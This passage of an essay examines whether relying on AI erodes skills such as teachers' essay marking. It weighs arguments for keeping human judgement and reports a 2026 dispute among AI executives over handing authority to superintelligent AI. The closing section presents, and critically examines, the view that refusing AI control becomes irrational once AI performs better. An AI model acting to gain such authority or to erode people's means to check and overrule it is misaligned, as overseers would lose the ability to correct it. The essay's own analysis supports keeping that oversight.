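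Hamsa Bastani and Angel Tsai-Hsuan Chung have since tested a tutor that chooses the order of problems to suit each student. In the Mack Institute interview *Hamsa Bastani and Angel Tsai-Hsuan Chung On More Effective Classroom AI*, they report that tailoring the order raised final exam scores by about 0.15 standard deviations. Both groups had the same AI tutor, so the trial shows that a tutor's design can affect exam scores. It doesn't show whether students learn more with a tutor than without one.

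Making people aware of how they use AI may prevent some loss of skill. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), people who received feedback on their use of an assistant scored about as well in an unaided test as people who had never had the assistant. Like GPT Tutor, the feedback seems to have preserved people's skills but not improved them.

### Do teachers become worse markers?

None of the marking experiments described in earlier sections can show whether teachers lose skill this way, because none took the software away after teachers had used it for a long time. The experiment with Chinese trainee teachers came closest, but the trainees did not mark new essays alone afterwards. They may have learned something about marking from the program, or they may only have moved their marks closer to its marks.

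Evidence from other kinds of work gives some reason to guess that Anna's judgement will fade and some reason to guess that it won't. Judging an essay is more like the pilots' navigation than their handling of the controls, which suggests that it could fade. But unlike a pilot who drifts off course and soon finds out, a teacher may never learn that she gave an essay the wrong mark, so years of marking may do less to maintain Anna's judgement than one would think. If the software's scores were good, comparing them with her own might even improve it, as the better Japanese endoscopists seem to have improved with AI. New teachers are probably at more risk than she is, because they would miss the practice that formed her judgement.

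Asking teachers whether their marking has suffered would not be a reliable test, because the Turkish students judged their own learning so badly. Fan (2026) proposes a general method in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*. Researchers would link records of consenting participants' AI use to independent tests of what those participants can do without it, and would randomly vary whether the AI gives them answers, hints, feedback or evaluation.

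To test for loss of skill in marking, researchers could randomly assign experienced teachers to three groups. One would mark by hand, another would see the software's score before marking, and the third would see it only after entering their own mark. Every teacher would mark a set of essays unaided at the start and a comparable set after two years. They would then all mark by hand for a month and take a third test, to show whether any decline was only a temporary habit. Newly qualified teachers would need a separate trial comparing those who learned to mark with the software with those who learned without it.

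The tests would need reliable reference marks, obtained by averaging the marks of many people who have never seen the software's scores. They should also include some essays with an obvious fault, such as answering the wrong question, so that the result does not depend entirely on agreement between markers.

Such a trial would not have to be very large. Suppose that each test asks for a pass-or-fail decision on 100 essays, that teachers agree with the reference panel on about 70, and that the researchers want to detect a difference of five essays between two groups. The number of teachers needed in each group is roughly:

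n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / Δ²

Δ, the difference to detect, is 5, and σ is the standard deviation of the change in a teacher's score between tests. The 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. Luck alone would make σ about 6.5. If the true change also varies between teachers, with a standard deviation of 5, then σ is √(6.5² + 5²), or about 8.2, and n is about 42. The Greek experiment recruited more than 1,300 teachers. The harder part would be persuading schools to randomly assign which teachers use the software for two years, and to keep using the same version while better ones came out.

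### Skills that may not be worth keeping

Many adults can no longer do long division, and few of them miss it. People have often worried about what new tools would do to the mind. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) contrasts the small body of field evidence that AI causes deskilling with a much larger body of contrary findings about earlier technologies. Perhaps teachers will also lose the skill of marking essays by hand, and few will miss it.

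Long division is a safe skill to lose because a calculator is nearly always to hand and nearly always right. Its user can also check the answer by multiplying, which does not require long division. Where a machine is sometimes unavailable, the loss has a price, and it is possible to estimate how much the machine must be used to make up for it. According to Zhou, a review of 44 randomised trials found that doctors detected adenomas in 44.7% of colonoscopies with AI and 36.7% without it, a gain of eight percentage points. Suppose that doctors really do detect six points fewer when the AI is off, as in Poland. If the AI is on in a share q of procedures, the average change is:

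8q − 6(1 − q)

This is positive once q passes about 43%. Budzyń and colleagues reply that the doctors in those trials may have performed below their usual standard without AI because they too had got used to it. If they were six points below that standard, AI raises detection by only two points over that of a doctor who has never used it, and the break-even share rises to 75%. These figures are only a rough guide, because they come from different countries and count adenomas, not lives saved. They suggest that a hospital with AI in every room could find more adenomas despite some deskilling, but that one with AI in half its rooms might find fewer than if it had bought none.

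The harm also depends on whether other abilities rely on the skill, so never-skilling can be serious even where deskilling is harmless. Liu and colleagues argue that a child who never masters fractions will struggle with algebra, even though a machine can do both. An adult who learned fractions, used them to learn algebra and then forgot how to divide one fraction by another has lost much less.

Essay marking differs from long division because there is no easier way to check the result. To find out whether a mark of 14 is right, somebody has to read the essay and judge it, so anyone whose job includes checking the software still needs to be able to mark. A school could reasonably let its teachers lose some of their skill if it used the software only for feedback on drafts, where mistakes do little harm, and if enough good markers remained elsewhere. Exam boards would still need those markers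 to test each new version of the software. At present they can recruit them from teachers who have spent years marking by hand.

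## Arguments for keeping some judgements in human hands

An exam board needs good human markers to test its software because the software might be wrong. That reason for keeping people in practice gets weaker as the software improves. Philosophers and computer scientists have offered other reasons, some of which would apply even to a machine that made fewer mistakes than any person.

### Judgement and calculation

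Weizenbaum's objection to giving computers certain decisions grew out of his experience with ELIZA, a program that only followed rules for rearranging words. Its best-known version imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning the user's sentences into questions. People confided in it, and Berry (2023), in *The Limits of Computation*, describes how startled Weizenbaum was when they quickly became emotionally involved with it.

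In his 1976 book Weizenbaum drew a line between judgement and calculation. Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a summary of the book, describes this as the difference between choosing and deciding. Deciding is a matter of computation, so people can program it. Choosing depends on judgement, which takes in emotions and other things that nobody can put into numbers. His argument goes roughly like this:

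1. Computers reach their decisions by calculation.
2. Some decisions, such as a judge's or a psychiatrist's, demand wisdom.
3. Nobody knows how to make a computer wise.
4. When a decision demands wisdom, a correct answer is not enough. The decision must also rest on grounds that a person could accept.
5. So people should not give these decisions to computers, even if the computers would often get them right.

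Weizenbaum accepted that computers might reach correct answers. *Judging Computation* quotes his objection that they would do so "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept", so the success of modern AI at expert tasks does not refute his argument. Suppose a program predicts from a burglar's address that he will reoffend. A judge who added a year to his sentence on that basis would be punishing him for where he lives, even if the prediction was correct.

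But the mistake here is using the address, and a human judge could make it too. People's actual reasons for their judgements are often poor. Essay markers let one feature of an essay influence how they judge the rest, and the pilots who shut down a healthy engine remembered warning signs that had not been there. Nobody can inspect the processes in a judge's brain either. If we can accept a human verdict despite all this, we need more reason to reject a computer's verdict than that the computer calculated it.

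Weizenbaum also left it unclear whether his objection was permanent. "Always and necessarily" suggests that no computer could ever qualify. But he also wrote that we should not "now" give computers such tasks, because we do not "now" know how to make them wise. He described the decisions of the machines he was writing about as a logical process with only one possible outcome. Today's language models can respond to irony in an essay or grief in a letter, and can give reasons much like those of a thoughtful person. People can still dispute whether this is wisdom, but they need a better argument than that computers cannot do these things.

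Weizenbaum's more general point still holds, that being able to give a task to a computer does not settle whether we should. His argument is most convincing for decisions where it matters who makes them. Part of the value of a judge's mercy may be that someone who knows what punishment is like could have imposed it and chose not to. The same sentence from a program might not give the defendant that. A patient having a colonoscopy, by contrast, mainly wants any growths found, whether by the doctor or the computer.

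### The duty to judge

Jovchevski and colleagues are concerned with people who formally keep a decision but leave it to the machine in practice. They start from the debate over autonomous weapons. Critics of these weapons argue that a person must decide whom to kill. A machine cannot appreciate the worth of a human life, they say, so letting it decide disregards the dignity of the people it might kill. Jovchevski and colleagues add that the person must do more than approve the machine's recommendation. Anyone who makes a decision with grave consequences must be able to justify it with reasons that bear on the particular case.

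Strong automation bias, in which people follow a machine despite having seen evidence against it, makes this difficult. In an example from Jovchevski and colleagues, a system classifies a lung nodule as benign. The radiologist sees the nodule's irregular, spiky edges and knows that the patient has a long history of smoking, both well-known warning signs, but discharges the patient because the system is usually right. If the patient later asked why, the radiologist could cite the system's record but would have no medical reason for ignoring the signs. Jovchevski and colleagues think this falls short of what the patient is owed. They consider such a mistake more troubling than the same mistake by a machine with full authority to decide.

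They also argue that the radiologist has lost some autonomy by acting against a belief that the nodule is probably not benign. They concede that this does not apply to someone who is unsure and sincerely trusts the system more. Even where it applies, the loss of autonomy matters little compared with the patient's interest in the right diagnosis.

Responsible people defer to better judges all the time, which poses a difficulty for the duty to judge. A family doctor who suspects a heart defect will usually accept a cardiologist's report that the heart is normal, because of the cardiologist's greater expertise. If a person's record can justify deference, a machine's record should be able to as well. Anna and the more accurate software disagreed about 23 essays, and the software was right about 19 of them, so most of those students would have been better off if she had deferred.

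Jovchevski and colleagues accept much of this. They say that deference can be rational when a system reliably and significantly outperforms people at a task they cannot check, or cannot check in a reasonable time, and that human intervention might then even be undesirable. They object when people have contrary evidence in front of them and do nothing with it.

The family doctor can ring the cardiologist and ask whether the report took account of the murmur she heard. The radiologist could ask a similar question about the system. Deferring to it might be reasonable if its output already reflected the patient's smoking history, but if it had used only the image, the radiologist had important information that it lacked. A sensible version of the duty would therefore require people to find out whether the machine's output already reflects the contrary evidence, without requiring them to prefer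 their own opinion.

A cardiologist can also be held to account for a bad report. Berry quotes Weizenbaum's warning from 1972 that "no human is any longer responsible" for a machine's output, which leaves people no basis for challenging it. A law can prevent this by making a hospital or an exam board answerable for its software's output. But some people may defer to software because it protects them from blame. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not think risk-assessment tools were particularly reliable. They preferred to use them anyway because the tools reduced the personal and professional risks of a decision, and the comparison with a trusted specialist does not excuse deferring for that reason.

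### Practice at judging others

The philosopher Shannon Vallor (2014) argues in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* that practical wisdom and good character depend on moral skills. She worries that new technologies, such as automated weapons and social robots, could erode these skills if people no longer have to make moral decisions. Brian Patrick Green, in *Artificial intelligence decision making and moral deskilling*, applies the idea to AI and predicts that people who delegate moral decisions to it will get worse at making them unless they take steps to prevent this.

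One possible reason to keep some decisions in human hands is that people may learn to judge others fairly by doing it, and lose the ability when they stop. If machines decide who gets a loan, a university place or a prison sentence, fewer people will practise, but people will still need the skill as parents, colleagues and voters. If so, handing over these decisions would do some harm even if the machines decided every case better than people would.

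The weakest part of this argument is the assumption that practice carries over from one kind of judgement to another. Marking has taught Anna to be fair to essays whose opinions she dislikes. That might help her settle a quarrel between two pupils fairly, or it might only help her mark essays. The studies of doctors, pilots and students did not test moral judgement. The *TWCF Project Description*, a research plan from the Australian National University, says the technology is too new and powerful for researchers to wait for a long-term study. It proposes to test the argument with philosophical analysis and psychological experiments.

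Vallor thinks technology could also help people develop moral skills, so decline is not inevitable, but she worries that market and cultural forces are not pushing it in that direction. *AI and the Automation of Wisdom* adds that past automation eventually created new kinds of work in which people could develop expertise, but that present conditions may disrupt this pattern.

Even if Vallor is right, it seems unfair to subject people to more wrong decisions so that the judge can practise. Suppose again that Anna gets 20 pass-or-fail decisions in 100 wrong and the software gets five wrong. If the school keeps her marking for the sake of her character, 15 more students in every 100 will get the wrong result. In a criminal court, a wrong decision could mean years in prison. Hospitals let trainee surgeons operate on real patients, but the trainees are supervised, and future patients will need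 them. This justification would be much weaker if machines operated better than any surgeon.

Anna could practise without deciding anything, by marking mock exams or arguing about old scripts with other teachers, as in the meetings that Sarah Freedman did not want to lose. Some moral learning may need real consequences, since somebody who sentences imaginary offenders never has to live with having sent a person to prison. But that is a poor reason to give a real defendant a worse judge. The need for practice is therefore a better argument for human judgement in everyday matters, where mistakes do little harm, than in the life-and-death decisions that concern Jovchevski and colleagues.

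### Machines that nobody can check

The remaining argument is about society as a whole:

1. A machine that makes important decisions may be wrong, or may keep applying a standard that people no longer accept.
2. To correct or withdraw it, people have to recognise the problem and be able to do the work another way.
3. They lose both abilities if they leave the work entirely to the machine.
4. So a society that hands over a kind of judgement completely may be unable to take it back.

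One argument for keeping some judgements in human hands is that people may not understand the systems they would otherwise have to trust. In an early version, a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology titled *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, Rosenberg (1980) argues that there is a strong relationship between how incomprehensible a system is and how far people are forced to trust it. In 2016 the philosopher John Danaher developed a political version, which he called the threat of algocracy, or rule by algorithm. Danaher is mainly concerned with legitimacy. He argues that people should be able to understand and take part in the procedures that govern them, so an algorithm that shuts them out is objectionable even if it produces good results.

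People can check a system without understanding how it works, for example by comparing its marks with those given by readers who have not seen the system's marks. Weizenbaum thought that even huge systems could be comprehensible if they were models of robust theories. Nobody builds a language model from a theory of good writing, so a school that uses one to mark writing depends heavily on such checks.

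It may be enough for a few specialists to check a machine's judgements. Hardly anyone can tell whether a bridge design is sound, but people cross bridges safely because some engineers can. An exam board could keep 50 expert readers, have them mark a random sample of essays every year without seeing the program's scores, and publish the results. This would largely address the worry about undetected errors, provided the readers were independent and kept in practice. Independence matters because it is not enough for someone to know about the errors. In the Post Office scandal, some people knew about Horizon's faults, but the sub-postmasters on trial did not learn of them.

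Withdrawing a machine takes many more people than checking it. Without its scoring engine, Texas would have needed people to mark about three and a half times as many test answers in spring 2024. Fifty specialists could have warned the state that the engine had failed, but could not have marked the extra seven million answers. A state can delay exam results while it hires markers, but patients cannot wait for new radiologists to be trained if a hospital loses its diagnostic software.

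Danaher's worry about legitimacy would also remain if only a few specialists could understand how a government made its decisions, because everyone else would still be shut out. He modelled his argument on an objection to rule by experts, that knowing better than other people does not by itself give anyone the right to rule them. Being shut out matters more for decisions that many people want a say in, such as what schools teach and reward, than for those that few do, such as how a radiologist reads a scan.

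### A marker better than any teacher

A hypothetical marking program is far better than any that researchers have tested. Its marks are closer than any teacher's to those a large panel of excellent readers would give with unlimited time. It marks without favouritism, nobody can trick it, and it explains each mark within seconds. Anna's school gives it all the marking, and no person reads the essays.

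Weizenbaum's argument has little force here. Marking an essay against a published standard rarely calls for mercy, and a good reader could accept the program's reasons. The duty to judge would not require Anna to check the marks either. When she disagreed with the program, she would probably be wrong, so her changes would usually harm students. If Jovchevski and colleagues are right that rubber-stamping a decision is worse than openly delegating it, the school should not ask her to approve the marks.

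Someone would still have to answer for judgements made by machines. Lundgren (2024) points out in *Large Language Models in Student Assessment* that marking is an exercise of public authority in many countries. When an AI does the marking, responsibility could lie with the developer, the institution or the teacher. However, a law could make the school responsible and give students a right of appeal without requiring a person to read every essay.

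Anna would gradually lose her skill at marking, but it would be wrong to give students worse marking to prevent this. She would also know less about her students. Lundgren asks whether teachers who no longer mark would still be able to see what their students had understood and adjust their courses. Lundgren doubts that the program's reports could fully replace reading the essays closely, even though it could tell her that half the class had misread the same scene in *Macbeth*, and might even mention that a cheerful student had started writing about death.

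The danger of dependence is harder to dismiss. The thought experiment assumes that the program is better than any teacher, but a real school would need evidence of that, which would have to come from good readers. The standard might also change, so a program that perfectly matched the judgement of excellent readers in 2026 might undervalue a kind of essay that their successors would admire in 2046. People would still read books and newspapers, but few would have read enough essays by 16-year-olds to say what a good one looks like. The school would need some people to keep reading essays, though they wouldn't have to read every one.

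Many people object to machine marking simply because they think someone should read what a student writes. *Machine Scoring Fails the Test*, a statement approved in April 2013 by NCTE, the American association of English teachers, makes this objection alongside several others, most of which concern accuracy. For example, it says that computers cannot recognise logic or humour, and that students can game them. The imagined program has none of these faults. But NCTE also says that computer scoring takes away the purpose of writing, which is to create interaction between people, and teaches students that writing is not worth their time because reading it is not worth their teachers' time.

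The University of Cambridge reports similar views from the staff and students who took part in the 2026 marking project. They saw human marking and feedback as an essential part of a "social contract" between academics and students. Many of the students would feel cheated by AI marking, and staff feared a loss of trust, motivation and professional judgement. Yet the focus groups found it difficult to tell AI feedback from human feedback when the two were about the same length. Some participants objected to the AI's comments only after learning that an AI had written them.

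The students were not necessarily confused, since they may value feedback partly as a sign that somebody took their ideas seriously. A letter of condolence likewise loses much of its value if the recipient discovers that the sender had a secretary write it, although every word is the same. But focus groups are better at revealing people's reasons than at measuring how many people share them. The students may also have felt cheated partly because they expected a human to mark their work, which future students would not expect.

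The objection is weaker for final exams than for ordinary schoolwork. An exam marker is usually a stranger who has many scripts to mark and will never reply to the student. Many universities already hide students' names from markers, giving up some of the personal relationship to make marking fairer. A student who thinks a teacher dislikes her might be relieved that an impartial program will decide her grade. Automated marking would also give every student faster feedback.

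Lundgren suggests that reliable AI marking could free teachers for more personal teaching and mentoring. Deborah Talmi, who leads the Cambridge project, also thinks that automating some of the labour might give academics more time with students, although the project opposes letting AI decide final marks. Neither has measured whether this happens. A school could use the saved hours to assign Anna more students instead of giving her more time with the ones she has.

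With today's programs, it makes sense to use machines for feedback on drafts, where errors do little harm, and people for final exams. With the perfect marker, it would make more sense to use the machine for exams, where students would gain most from its accuracy and fairness, and people for class essays, where students would lose most from having no reader. The school could let the program give all the marks and have Anna read a few essays by each student every term and reply to what they say. Each student would then have a reader, though this would take up some of the time the program saved.

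### Governing and completing a task

In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued publicly about a much larger handover. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for the news site Axios that some employees of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more intelligent than people. They think it becomes irrational or even unethical to refuse an AI control once it can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person. As an example, supporters say that people should drive much less or not at all once statistics show that self-driving cars are safer.

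Mills linked this view to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said in February that society would want to hand "life-critical, safety-critical cases" to AI. Mills also reported that Amodei thought people would in many cases want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

Leaders of Anthropic's rivals defended human control without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. According to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, a Newsweek report, he said that people needed to stay in control even as the systems became more capable. Critics told Axios that giving up some decisions would start a slide towards giving up free will, an argument that applies even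 if the AI makes good decisions.

The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports a lecture in which Ball said the AI industry had largely accepted that AI will take increasing control of companies and governing bodies. According to Ball, people in the industry agree that this future is inevitable, though not that it is good. He objected to the idea that people have no choice and urged the audience to reject the consensus.

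Amodei said it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. In *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, Constantin (2026) reports that he called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea", but said that letting it complete a particular task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, was a different matter. In *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, Mills (2026) quotes his view that more freedom for AI in such tasks is "clearly desirable in many cases" and will save many lives. He also thought that limits might be needed on automation that threatens jobs and on AI that develops more powerful AI.

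Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, compared the question of human control to old arguments about autocracy, saying that even if a central authority made decisions more efficiently, that would not justify giving up self-determination. He also accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products or facing difficult questions. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, agreed about the slogans. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks. Anthropic said that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight, and Axios stood by its report.

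The two chief executives have similar stated positions on governance. Altman also called gradually handing society's future over to AI a "terrible idea". It is harder to say which decisions count as governing. With a self-driving car, the passenger chooses the destination and nearly everyone agrees that fewer crashes are better, so statistics can show whether the car drives better than a person. Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* considered a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources. People disagree about what distribution is fair, and no safety record can settle that disagreement. The car analogy therefore supports handing over tasks that have an agreed measure of success, but it is little help in choosing the measure.

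By this test, marking an essay is a task, while deciding what counts as good writing is closer to governing. But a program that marked every school exam in a country could blur the difference. Its marks would help decide who went to university, and teachers would start to teach whatever earned high marks. The public might never have agreed to give a program that much influence. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's fear that within five to 20 years people "will just have no idea what is happening anymore" in finance, politics or science. This could happen through a long series of handovers that each looked like a harmless task.

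Amodei's distinction and a general commitment to human control prevent this only if people keep the means to intervene. An education ministry would still govern its exams if it set the marking criteria, had independent readers check the program's marks and could hold an exam without the program. If it dismissed those readers, it could still legally overrule the program but would have no good way of knowing when to.
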